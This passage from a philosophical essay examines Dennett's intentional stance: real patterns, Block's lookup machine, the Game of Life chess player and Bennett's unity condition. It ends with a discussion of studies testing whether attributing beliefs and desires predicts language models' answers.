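H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

| Noise | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved before stating the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 33% | 823 | 77 |
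| 50% | 900 | 0 |

Stating the rule also takes some bits. If it takes 50, using the rule still shortens the message by 120 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong, so a pattern can be real even if it has many exceptions. When half the dots are wrong, the rule only makes the message longer.

This test excludes the lectern, whoever is watching. The shortest description of the lectern's movements is that it doesn't move, and adding a belief and a desire makes that description longer. For people, adding beliefs and desires makes the description far shorter. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at them, but nobody will ever predict this by tracing the light from the brick to the eye and the signals from nerve to nerve. Dennett made the same point about a chess player built inside the Game of Life, a simulated world that runs on a single rule.

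The test has limits when we apply it to people, because nobody has counted how many bits it takes to describe a person's beliefs and desires. The description is also short partly because the reader already knows so much about how people behave. And a short description needn't involve beliefs, since we can describe a clock's ticking very briefly without them. So Dennett must further claim that, for some systems, the best short description is in terms of beliefs and goals.

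### Mild realism

Dennett called his position mild realism, the view that beliefs are objective patterns in behaviour, visible only from the intentional stance. Jerry Fodor, by contrast, thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, like sentences in a language of thought. Richard Rorty thought that the pattern exists only in the minds of observers. Against Rorty, Dennett pointed out that astrologers also see patterns in human affairs, but that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns.

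Dennett replied to Fodor with another set of pictures. He started with dots that thinned out gradually on either side of five centres, then repeatedly picked small groups of dots at random and recoloured each group to match its majority. After enough rounds, bars with fairly sharp edges appeared. Similarly, he suggested, beliefs may seem as precise as sentences because people have to put them into words. He claimed only to have shown that a clear pattern in behaviour doesn't require an equally clear one in the brain, not to have refuted Fodor.

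Mild realism also allows two different patterns to be real in the same data. Suppose Jones bets on the colour of the next dot in the picture with 33% noise. He uses the simple rule for the bars and allows for his error rate when he looks for odds. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but his calculations take much longer. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no reason to call either pattern an illusion.

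Dennett imagined Jones and Brown interpreting a woman named Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett thought that even if she did, this wouldn't show that Brown had understood her and Jones had not. Jones may have been right on other occasions when Brown was wrong, and their overall records may be equally good. In that case, he thought, there would be no deeper fact about which interpretation described her real beliefs, and the choice between them would be up to the observer.

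This concedes part of Nozick's objection. Whether Ella has beliefs doesn't depend on the observer, but exactly which beliefs she has sometimes might. Dennett expected this to be rare in practice. In *True Believers*, he borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the less likely that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense, and human behaviour is like a very long message. Even so, there may be no clear answer to what someone believes in cases of self-deception, and Dennett thought the lack of an answer was an objective fact.

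### The right behaviour from the wrong insides

If beliefs are patterns in behaviour, two systems that would behave identically in all circumstances should have the same beliefs. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that challenges this. Block was writing about intelligence, in the sense of having any thought or reason at all, but the example raises the same problem for belief.

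Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines programmers who list all the ones in which one side always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would, and store them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person answers, it does the same with the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. The machine can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence belongs to the programmers.

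The intentional stance would work very well on this machine. Someone who knew what Aunt Bertha believed and wanted could predict many of its replies. If having beliefs is just being predictable in this way, the machine seems to have beliefs much like hers.

Block thought a system could be intelligent without working as we do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds process information differently, and thought it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. But he claimed that at least one way of producing the right behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. He compared his machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but we stop admiring his chess once we learn how he does it.

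The typing machine has almost no contact with the world, so it can't discuss this week's news unless the programmers update it. Block suggested that they could instead make it imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years. He also argued that the same method could control a robot. The robot's senses need only distinguish a finite number of inputs, so in principle the programmers could list a response to every sequence of sights and sounds it might encounter in a given time.

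In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case, in which a computer on Mars controls a brainless human body by radio. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do next, given any history of stimulation. The body behaves like a person, so we can use the intentional stance to predict its behaviour as well as we predict each other's. But Peacocke thought the body had no beliefs.

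Peacocke's case is a problem for mild realism because the computer looks up what a person would do instead of working it out, and nothing in the body's behaviour reveals this. The radio link isn't the problem, because in Dennett's story *Where Am I?* (1978) his own brain controls his body by radio from a vat, and nobody would conclude that he had stopped thinking.

### Dennett's replies

One objection is that no such machine could exist. Block considered a rough estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that his machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence just is the capacity to respond sensibly, then anything with that capacity must be intelligent, even in a universe with different physics.

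Dennett didn't think a theory of mind had to cover every logical possibility, and he used magnets to explain why. Magnets attract iron and have a particular internal structure. We could ask whether something with only one of these properties would be a magnet, but a physicist who found such a thing would have more important questions to answer than what to call it. Dennett took the same attitude to belief. He agreed that a brain full of sawdust couldn't have beliefs, because in the real world nothing behaves as people do without a suitable internal structure.

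At a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence requires responding sensibly while avoiding a combinatorial explosion, in which each extra step multiplies the resources needed. Block replied that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on what happens inside the system. He was right. The condition isn't arbitrary, since any real system has limited memory and time, but it still restricts how the system produces its behaviour.

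In *Get Real*, Dennett also questioned whether looking up an answer is a sign of mindlessness. A ship's navigator uses tables of calculations that someone did in advance, which is more sensible than doing the trigonometry at sea. If we discovered that Oscar Wilde lay awake at night composing witty replies and memorising them for later use, we might be disappointed, but the wit would still be his. Dennett argued that the replies of Block's machine would likewise show that an intelligent agent had been at work, even if we weren't sure who it was.

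The comparison with Wilde is weaker than it seems, because Wilde composed and delivered the replies himself, whereas in Block's case the programmers did the thinking and the machine delivers the results. Dennett's argument shows that there is intelligence behind the conversation, which Block never denied, but it doesn't show that the machine has any. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. That would rescue a theory based on behaviour only if the robot and Peacocke's body also showed this difference in behaviour.

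### Are beliefs useful fictions?

Critics have often accused Dennett of turning beliefs into useful fictions. He had compared them to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points, not physical parts of anything. In *Real Patterns*, he noted that one critic objected that centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and another that they are obviously real. Dennett contrasted centres of gravity with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost. It is just as well defined, but nobody can predict anything with it. He thought that centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they help us describe real forces, and that beliefs do for a similar reason.

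Beliefs also help us predict what will happen if we change something. A restaurant that puts up a sign reading "Free Lunch" will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will understand it. Changing the colour of the letters will affect the size of the crowd much less than changing what people take them to mean. Dennett argued that anyone who finds such a pattern has found a cause.

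The charge is more convincing for exact lists of beliefs. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman named Pierre who hears that "Londres" is pretty and believes it. Pierre later moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and concludes that London is not pretty, without realising that London and Londres are the same city. The puzzle is whether he believes that London is pretty. Dennett thought that we know exactly what state of mind Pierre is in, and that the puzzle comes from insisting on a list of the sentences he believes. By 1994 he no longer called his view instrumentalism, the usual name for treating a theory as only a tool for prediction, but he still described talk of beliefs as a heavily idealised simplification.

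People's beliefs are therefore not fictions, although some of the precision we attribute to them may be fictional. Block's machine poses a more serious problem. Either it has beliefs like Aunt Bertha's, or having beliefs takes more than fitting the pattern. Dennett was probably right that nobody will ever build such a machine, but that doesn't settle which of these is true.

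## How belief-and-goal descriptions compare with mechanistic ones

A mechanistic description explains a system by its parts and how they causally interact, without mentioning beliefs or goals. Having such a description doesn't always let someone predict what the system will do, even when the mechanism is very simple. For example, it takes a minute to explain how Block's conversation machine looks up what to say next, but someone who knew only this couldn't guess a single reply. Someone who knew Aunt Bertha, the person the machine imitates, could guess many of them.

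### A chess player in the Game of Life

The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a simulated world on a grid of square cells. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Time moves in steps. If exactly two of a cell's neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. Dennett liked this world because it has no hidden parts and no chance events, so anyone who applies the rule to every cell will predict the next step perfectly.

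In Conway's Game of Life, three cells in a row flip between a horizontal and a vertical line forever. Five cells in a certain arrangement form a glider, which regains its shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. No cell moves. *The Existence of Software* compares the glider to a pattern of light that travels across a scoreboard while the bulbs stay put. Another shape, the eater, can destroy a glider in four steps and then repair itself. People who know about gliders and eaters can predict a collision without applying the cell rule, but their predictions are only usually right, because stray debris can break either shape.

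With enough of these parts, someone could build a computer on the grid that can run any program, including one that plays chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-copying machine containing such a computer would take about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across, and anyone far enough away to see all of it would see only a hazy glow.

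Dennett imagined a computer built in Conway's Game of Life playing chess against itself. A viewer could describe it as cells, as gliders and eaters, as a computer moving between states, or as a chess player trying to checkmate. To use the last description, the viewer must work out which streams of gliders stand for which moves. They can then look for White's best move and predict which gliders will appear next.

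Suppose the machine has 10¹³ cells and takes 300,000 steps to choose a move. Predicting the move from the cell rule requires applying the rule 3 × 10¹⁸ times. A computer that applied it a billion times a second would need about 95 years.

### Five differences

The table compares the cell rule with chess reasons as ways of predicting this machine.

| | Cell rule | Chess reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The state of every cell | The position, the rules of chess, a key for reading the moves and some idea of how well the program plays |
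| Computing cost | About 3 × 10¹⁸ applications of the rule per move | A few minutes' thought |
| Precision | Every cell at every step | The likeliest move, or a short list |
| Breakdown | Still exact, if the viewer includes the debris | Predictions fail |
| New circumstances | Any pattern on the grid, with a fresh calculation for each | Any chess position, and any other machine that plays well |

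Dennett held that when the stances give conflicting predictions, the one from physics is more reliable than the one from design, which is more reliable than the one from beliefs and goals. But the more reliable predictions take much more computing, and the descriptions behind them don't carry over to other systems. Accepting some errors to save work is often sensible. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate. Similarly, an anteater can treat a patch of ground as more or less full of ants, whereas a bird that eats insects has to track them one by one.

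The philosopher Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to describe people so much better than talk of beliefs does that we would give up such talk, except perhaps in daily life. Dennett agreed that a more detailed description would explain some of the behaviour the intentional stance gets wrong. But he doubted the extra accuracy would be worth the extra calculation, and invited anyone who disagreed to discuss the odds of a bet.

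Mechanistic descriptions have the clearest advantage when something breaks down, as with the alarm clock full of liquid helium. In other new circumstances, each kind of description has its own advantage. The cell rule covers anything that could happen on the grid, including the wreck of the chess machine. Predicting moves from the reasons for making them works only for things that play chess, but it works just as well for a silicon machine or a human opponent. In Dennett's example, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We know which way the mouse will go, even if we have never watched a mouse in a maze and know nothing about this one's training. Dennett added that psychologists of every school would struggle to design animal experiments without expectations of this kind.

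### Knowing a mechanism and computing what it will do

The rule of the Game of Life is short, but using it to predict even one move of the chess machine would take too much calculation to do by hand, however well a person understood the rule.

A mechanistic description can be hard to understand even when it is easy to calculate with. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network plays at a high level even without searching through future moves. A mechanistic description of it would consist mostly of a long list of numbers that look arbitrary, whereas saying that it wants to win at Go is very simple. But anyone with those numbers and a suitable computer can run the network and find out exactly how it responds to a position, without knowing why the move is good or even the rules of the game.

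This qualifies Dennett's remark that the best chess computers of 1971 were too complex for their own designers to predict. The designers couldn't work through the program by hand, but they could run a second copy of it. Someone who can do that hardly needs the intentional stance to predict the next move. They may still need it to predict how a different program would play, or what this one would do in positions they haven't run. We have neither a full description of a person nor a copy to run.

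### Two kinds of design stance

A description in terms of gliders and eaters falls between the other two, because it uses larger parts than the cell rule but doesn't mention chess. An observer can predict that an eater will destroy a glider without asking whether anyone put the eater there for that purpose. But as with the alarm clock, some predictions from design depend on what a designer wanted. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) argued in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* that Dennett had combined two different stances under one name.

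In the teleological design stance, the predictor gives a thing a purpose and its parts functions, without assuming anything about a designer. For example, investigators of a gas tank explosion may find that a spark from a light switch acted as the detonator. They don't mean that anyone designed it to do that. In the intentional designer stance, the predictor assumes that a rational designer gave the parts their functions. An engineer who explains a door buzzer this way takes its function to be what its designer intended, and so takes the intentional stance towards the designer.

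Belief-and-goal descriptions and mechanistic ones can give different answers about the same object. Archaeologists have found Babylonian vessels containing iron and copper that could produce an electric current. Someone who asks only what the vessels would be good for may conclude that they were batteries. A rival account is that the vessels held sacred scrolls, and that their makers chose iron and copper because they believed these metals protected the scrolls from divine terror. Someone could reach this second explanation only by considering what the makers believed.

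Vermaas and colleagues concluded that the teleological design stance assumes less than the intentional stance, while the intentional designer stance assumes more. When a prediction from function fails, a person can therefore consider the designers' beliefs and goals as well as the physics. For example, a European may find it odd that a working shopping website has fields for both a country and a state, but the form makes sense once they consider what its designers believed about their users. This explanation isn't mechanistic, because it replaces the website's apparent goals with those of its designers.

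### Bennett's unity condition

Physical explanations are deeper than explanations in terms of goals and can be more precise, so Jonathan Bennett asked why we shouldn't always prefer them. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he noted that Dennett sometimes defends the intentional stance by saying that we don't know the physical explanation, and often writes as if the choice needed no defence. Bennett proposed a stricter standard, which he called the unity condition, under which a goal explanation is justified when it unites behaviours that no single mechanistic explanation unites.

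His first example is a water animal that waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. It may well get food this way. But every case involves the same kind of stimulus and the same kind of movement, so we gain nothing by saying that the animal wants food and thinks it knows how to get it.

An animal might sometimes smell its prey, sometimes hear it and sometimes see it, and might run, swim or climb to reach it. On each occasion there is something the animal can do to get food, and it does it, but no single stimulus or movement is common to them all. Someone who recognises this pattern can predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if they can't say how. Animals also make mistakes, so Bennett allowed for situations in which food only seems to the animal to be available.

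Under this condition, a rival to the goal explanation must cover the behaviour in question without also covering everything else. The single rule of the Game of Life doesn't qualify. It covers everything the chess machine does, but it also covers every glider and every piece of debris, so we can't learn from it what the machine's good moves have in common.

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. It closes a switch whenever its temperature falls below a certain point, so a description of that one mechanism covers every case. Bennett thought this could explain why people feel it is wrong to talk about a thermostat's thoughts. Dennett's improved thermostat would do much better, because only the aim of keeping the room warm unites its many ways of detecting and dealing with cold.

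Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, also described how to apply the idea in an experiment. Suppose a monkey makes the same movements whenever it catches a certain smell, the smell usually means a leopard is near, and the movements usually get the monkey away. The monkey could be avoiding leopards or just responding to the smell. To find out, researchers should sometimes give it other evidence of a leopard, and sometimes make escape require a different movement. It may need a few trials to learn. If it still does what the situation requires, the leopard explanation covers cases that the smell explanation does not.

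### Where Bennett and Dennett part

Bennett thought his condition picks out the systems that are genuinely intentional. He accepted that it is a matter of degree, but said that some things do not qualify at all. He also advised Dennett to stop using the word "stance", because it makes attributing beliefs sound more optional than Dennett thought it was.

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, replied that nothing is intentional in the ideal sense, just as no bearing is frictionless, and that there are only better and worse approximations. Some human engineers have brilliant insights, while others adopt whatever solution occurs to them. He asked how flexible a system would have to be to count as the real thing. Another theorist may see only "inflationary shorthand for a mere disjunction of tropisms" (a list of automatic responses) where Bennett sees a concept that unites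 an animal's behaviour.

Dennett and Bennett also disagreed about how to tell when an animal has made a mistake. An animal that eats flies sometimes snaps up a piece of bark of the same size and shape. We could say that it wrongly thinks it is getting a fly, or that it correctly thinks it is getting something small and dark. Dennett looked to evolution for the answer. If natural selection favoured the behaviour because it usually catches flies, then snapping at bark is a mistake. Bennett preferred to look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways and otherwise ignores bark, then it is after flies, and we can say so without knowing anything about its ancestors. This favours Bennett, because people attributed beliefs to animals long before they knew about natural selection.

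Dennett is right that the unity condition draws no sharp line. Bennett himself allowed that two or three mechanistic generalisations might be preferable to one about goals, and he didn't say how many would be too many. But that doesn't make the choice a matter of taste. A list of automatic responses compiled from past behaviour gives us no reason to expect an animal to dig for food if it has never done so before. If the animal does dig, that supports the goal explanation.

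### Weighing agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues worked out how to calculate the strength of such evidence. Inverse planning is a way to infer what a thing wants, assuming that it is an agent, whereas they wanted to know whether to describe it as an agent at all. They call something a device when they describe it by a rule for turning inputs into outputs, and an agent when they describe it by a goal that it pursues.

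Since there are many possible devices and many possible agents, the observer uses a weighted average of each kind. The average probability that the agent models give to the observed behaviour is

P(behaviour | agent) = Σ weight of model × P(behaviour | model)

where the sum runs over all the agent models, and the device models get the same treatment. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability. Bayes' rule then gives

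P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Suppose a cleaning robot always returns to its charger by the same route. It may be following a fixed list of turns (the device model) or looking for the shortest open path (the agent model). Somebody blocks the usual route twice, in different places, and each time the robot reaches the charger by a new route. Suppose each new route had a probability of 0.7 under the agent model and 0.1 under the device model. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they rise to 7 to 1 in favour of the agent model after the first new route and 49 to 1 after the second. The probability that the robot is better described as an agent is then 0.98.

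Later evidence can lower the odds in favour of the agent model. For example, the robot might then spend an evening pushing against a closed door. If the agent model gave that a probability of 0.05 and the device model gave it 0.5, the odds fall from 49:1 to 4.9:1. Routes that both models predict equally well do not change the odds, however many the observer sees.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that they moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In each agent model, the triangle wanted one of the balloons and usually took a shortest path to it, with some rate of error. In each device model, the triangle's next move depended on what was directly in front of it and which way it had last tried to go. That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible devices, before allowing for errors. The odds in the table follow from the likelihoods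 the researchers reported.

| Movement | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning at each wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Heading for one balloon, then another | Agent | About 700 trillion to 1 |
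| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route produced stronger evidence of agency than the direct one. Because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach, even a poor attempt was difficult to explain as a series of reactions to whatever was directly ahead.

These odds depend heavily on which models the observer considers. For the triangle that changed balloons, the researchers used agent models that can switch goals. Without the ability to switch, the same movement favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. They also noted that someone might describe the triangle that turned at each wall as trying to avoid walls. None of their agent models had that goal, so the result for this triangle shows only that a simple reaction explains its movement better than wanting a balloon does.

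Another limit is that the method compares two kinds of description, so it can rank one above the other even when both predict poorly. A model that gave each of the four directions an equal chance at every step would have predicted the random walk better than either the agents or the devices did. The researchers also did not check whether people would make the same judgements.

Orseau and colleagues also considered an ideal observer who includes every device that a computer program could describe, with shorter programs getting more weight. Some of those programs are themselves planners with a goal built in. A device description therefore needs to be longer than the agent description by at most the length of a planner, which limits the agent description's advantage. The limit becomes much weaker if the observer also counts the time each program takes to run, which people, unlike Nozick's Martians,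 can't ignore. But if the observer counts computing time for devices and not for agents' planning, almost everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggested penalising agent descriptions to correct for this.

### Must the two descriptions compete?

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, treat belief-and-goal and mechanistic descriptions as different kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, not as rival hypotheses. They proved that any system can be interpreted as acting as well as possible given some goal and some beliefs. The interpretation may be trivial, like the claim that a lectern wants to stay where it is. If we say that a system wants something its actions can't affect, nothing it does can be a mistake.

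To rule out such cases, we might require that the system's behaviour be the single best way of pursuing the goal, but this wouldn't give us a useful test for agents. McGregor and colleagues showed that all deterministic systems, and only those, can meet this requirement. A perfectly regular clock would therefore pass, while an animal whose choices were slightly random would fail.

Orseau and colleagues could accept all this, since they too say that we can describe any physical system either way. Their odds measure which description predicts better, and one can still predict better than the other when both are available. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking whether the physical workings of a system are consistent with treating its internal states as beliefs and its actions as the best ones given those beliefs, instead of comparing predictions. This is closer to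 what Block wanted, because it takes account of what happens inside the system.

McGregor and colleagues also found that the beliefs that fit a system's actions can differ from those its evidence supports. In their model, the system is trying to make something happen at least once and may not be able to tell whether it has succeeded. We can consistently interpret such a system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided it always assumes it hasn't succeeded yet. For example, someone who sends several messages hoping one will get through should plan the next as if none has, because if one has, what they do next makes no difference. An outside observer has no reason to make that assumption. Other interpretations of the same system don't require it, so the actions alone don't determine what the system believes.

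### Why the stance works

Explaining why the intentional stance succeeds can mean explaining where a system's good design came from or how its machinery works. Both are easy to explain for a thermostat, because its makers designed it to be easy to understand and use, and anyone can open it and see how it works. Dennett said the stance works on people because evolution has shaped us to believe and want what we ought to. He admitted that this explanation is true but tells us very little, because it leaves out how the brain does it, which nobody knew in 1981.

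Evolution does at least explain why we can expect rational behaviour to continue. Vermaas and colleagues describe the philosopher Ruth Millikan's argument about a creature that has come to behave rationally entirely by accident. If we knew this, we would be foolish to expect its rational behaviour to continue. Bennett made a similar point about the animal that has never dug for food. Either evolution or learning would be enough reason to expect it to have abilities we haven't seen. If its ancestors survived because they had many different ways of getting food, it probably inherited more of them than we have seen. If it learned from experience what works, we can expect it to have learned things when we weren't watching.

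Natural selection can only preserve useful variations that happen to arise, so it doesn't guarantee the best possible response to a problem. Dennett discussed snails with a parasite that castrates them, and he thought we could say only that the snails will or won't evolve the best response. If they don't, the parasite may wipe out its hosts and itself, or both may survive indefinitely. As Stich pointed out, natural selection can also favour false beliefs.

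Explanations of the machinery are more speculative. Behaviourists treat beliefs and desires as shorthand for a history of rewards. On this view, "someone wants ice cream" means that eating it has been rewarding in the past, so they tend to do things that get them more. Dennett remarked that even if this were true, we would learn very little from it about how the brain controls those tendencies.

On a more popular view, the stance works because the brain has the language of thought that Fodor defended. On this view, the parts of each internal state correspond roughly to the words we would use to express the belief, and when we say that someone drew a conclusion, a physical process in the brain follows the same steps as the reasoning we describe.

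Dennett thought the best argument for a language of thought was that a finite brain keeps learning new words, skills and theories without running into a combinatorial explosion. To do this, it must have a very economical way of representing things, and the only such system we know of is human language. He expected some version of the idea to prove correct, provided that its supporters didn't insist on the details. But he also pointed out that every model proposed so far had run into a combinatorial explosion of its own.

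By 1991, Dennett was giving more weight to the alternative that brains might settle into sensible habits of thought because those habits work, without containing any rules or sentences that spell them out. A bird's wing similarly follows the principles of aerodynamics, although they aren't written down anywhere in the bird. Many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, could then combine to produce what looks from outside like reasoning from beliefs. If so, we can infer from the success of the stance that a brain is well organised, but not how it is organised.

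Critics still ask why explaining people by their beliefs works so well if it doesn't truly describe what goes on inside them. Michael (2015), in *The intentional stance and cultural learning*, traces part of the answer to childhood. Young children take the intentional stance towards adults, which helps them learn from those adults and become more like them. As they do, they become easier to understand for other people who take the stance. The stance becomes more reliable partly because people grow up using it, and this can happen even if its descriptions of the mind are not literally true.

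This account would help explain why we usually find people from our own culture easier to predict than strangers. It can't fully explain why the stance works, and Michael didn't claim that it did. A child who understood nothing about what adults were trying to do couldn't start learning from them in this way, so the stance must work to some extent from the start. It must also work on clams and chess programs for some other reason, since they didn't grow up among the people who interpret them.

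## Whether attributing beliefs predicts what language models do

A language model is a program that developers train on a vast amount of human writing to predict what comes next in a text, and usually train further to answer as a helpful assistant. It is a hard case for the intentional stance because it can write in the voice of almost anyone, so a sentence that seems to express a belief may only be part of a role.

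People who work with language models attribute beliefs to them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a programmer who decides that Google's model Gemini wrongly thinks a project uses a particular tool. The programmer names the right tool in the prompt (the text that the model responds to) and tries again. This often works, but we can't learn from anecdotes how often it fails.

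### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how well an observer who has seen some of a model's answers about a case can predict the others by assuming the model has a certain degree of belief about it.

The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each case was a patient from an American health survey, and the model had to judge whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. The second used transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the others try to identify them before being eliminated. The model saw what one innocent player had seen and had to judge whether another player was a werewolf. In the third, the model read the materials from two conditions of a social science experiment and had to judge whether the first condition would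 produce the higher average result.

For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 separate responses. Three were judgements of likelihood: a numerical probability, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between ranges. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One let the model choose its own standard, and the other 12 stated a rule in one of three ways. For example, in one prompt they told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In another, they told it to assume that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In a third, they offered a bet that would win four points if the patient had the disease and lose one point otherwise. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet gains points on average when 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.2.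 Someone who acts on a belief and cares only about the average result should therefore give the same answer to all three.

The theory under test is that a single hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief that, say, the patient is ill. For each yes-or-no decision,

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each question from a set of training cases. They required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Together, α and β determine the value of *z* at which "yes" becomes likelier than "no", and β determines how sharply the answers change around that value.

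Suppose two models both switch at *z* = 0.2, but β is 3 for the first and 0.5 for the second. As *z* rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the chance of a yes rises from 8% to 95% for the first model, but only from 40% to 62% for the second. Knowing what the second model believes therefore helps us little in predicting what it will do. The strong models in the study were closer to the first case, and the weak ones to the second.

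The restrictions on the formula matter because a complicated enough rule could encode any set of 16 responses in one number, and we would then learn nothing by calling that number a belief.

### How well the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder set aside a fifth of the cases for testing. For each of these, they estimated *z* from the three likelihood judgements and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the judgements.

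The predictions were scored with two measures, the concordance index and R². The concordance index looks at pairs of cases in which the model responded differently, and is the share of those pairs that the predictions put in the right order. If a model recommended screening one patient but not another, for example, the predictions should give the first patient a higher chance of a "yes". Perfect ordering scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. R² measures how much of the variation in the responses the predictions account for. Exact predictions score 1, and always predicting the average response scores about 0.

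For the highly capable models, the concordance index was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 0.6 and 0.9. Weaker models scored much lower. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number alongside the degree of belief and using a more flexible formula, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted responses to a kind of question, or in a domain, that the observer had no examples of. The test covered only the 12 decisions that came with a stated rule. They fitted the formula to two of the three wordings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. For the most capable models, the concordance index stayed close to 1 and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Someone who had learned how such a model decides about patients and experiments could predict how it would vote in Werewolf, given some of its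 other answers about the same game. R² for Werewolf was lower when those other answers were only judgements of likelihood. For weaker models, predictions were much worse in unfamiliar settings than in familiar ones.

For the best models, the probability they stated gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all their other answers combined, so an observer hardly needs to infer anything. Weaker models' stated probabilities were a poorer guide, and the wording of the rule affected these models more. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Their answers to each wording still rose and fell with the same hidden number, so Smolin and Wilder didn't conclude that these models have no beliefs. A person who is 60% sure of something may also turn down a good bet on it, perhaps because they dislike risk.

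These results support the intentional stance and come close to what Bennett's unity condition requires. Three differently worded questions have little in common except that each calls for the model to use its belief in the same way, and an observer who attributes that belief to the model can predict its answer to a wording they haven't seen it respond to.

### What the test leaves out

Dennett's predictor works out what a system ought to believe from its situation, whereas Smolin and Wilder's observer infers what it believes from its other answers. The observer doesn't need to know anything about kidneys. A model that believed left-handed people were especially prone to kidney disease would do just as well on the test if its answers were consistent with that belief. The results therefore support only part of the rationality assumption, namely that the model's answers are consistent with each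 other.

To test the rest, someone would have to predict a model's decisions before asking it anything. For example, one patient was a 70-year-old man of normal weight with no history of high blood pressure, diabetes or cardiovascular disease. A predictor following Dennett's rules would read this description, work out what a well-informed reader would conclude, and predict that the model will conclude the same. We can't tell from the study how often such predictions would be right.

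Smolin and Wilder also covered only single decisions and unknowns with two possible answers, which they called a very limited part of what people use language models for. Every prompt asked the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate and then apply the rule. That may be how the strong models stayed consistent, but the predictions were still successful.

The prompts mostly told the models what to aim for, so the study gives little evidence about whether we can predict a model's behaviour from its own desires. The method in *True Believers* requires attributing desires as well as beliefs. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether models' stated preferences predict their effort. When asked to choose between pairs of outcomes, language models report preferring some to others. In the experiment, models could bring about outcomes they had said they preferred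 if they produced better work. The quality of their work changed when a prompt urged them to make an effort, told them to play a role or hinted at something harmful, but not when they had a chance to achieve a preferred outcome. Someone relying on the stated preferences would therefore have predicted the models' effort badly.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider two kinds of evidence that a model has beliefs: what it represents internally and how it is disposed to act. Smolin and Wilder tested only the second. They acknowledged that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Block would probably have taken that view, because his conversation machine could pass the same test if its programmers had stored consistent answers.

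### Sincere belief and role-play

Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind take a view of belief much like Dennett's. But they argue that language models are often harder to interpret this way than people or animals, because what the models seem to believe changes so easily with the context.

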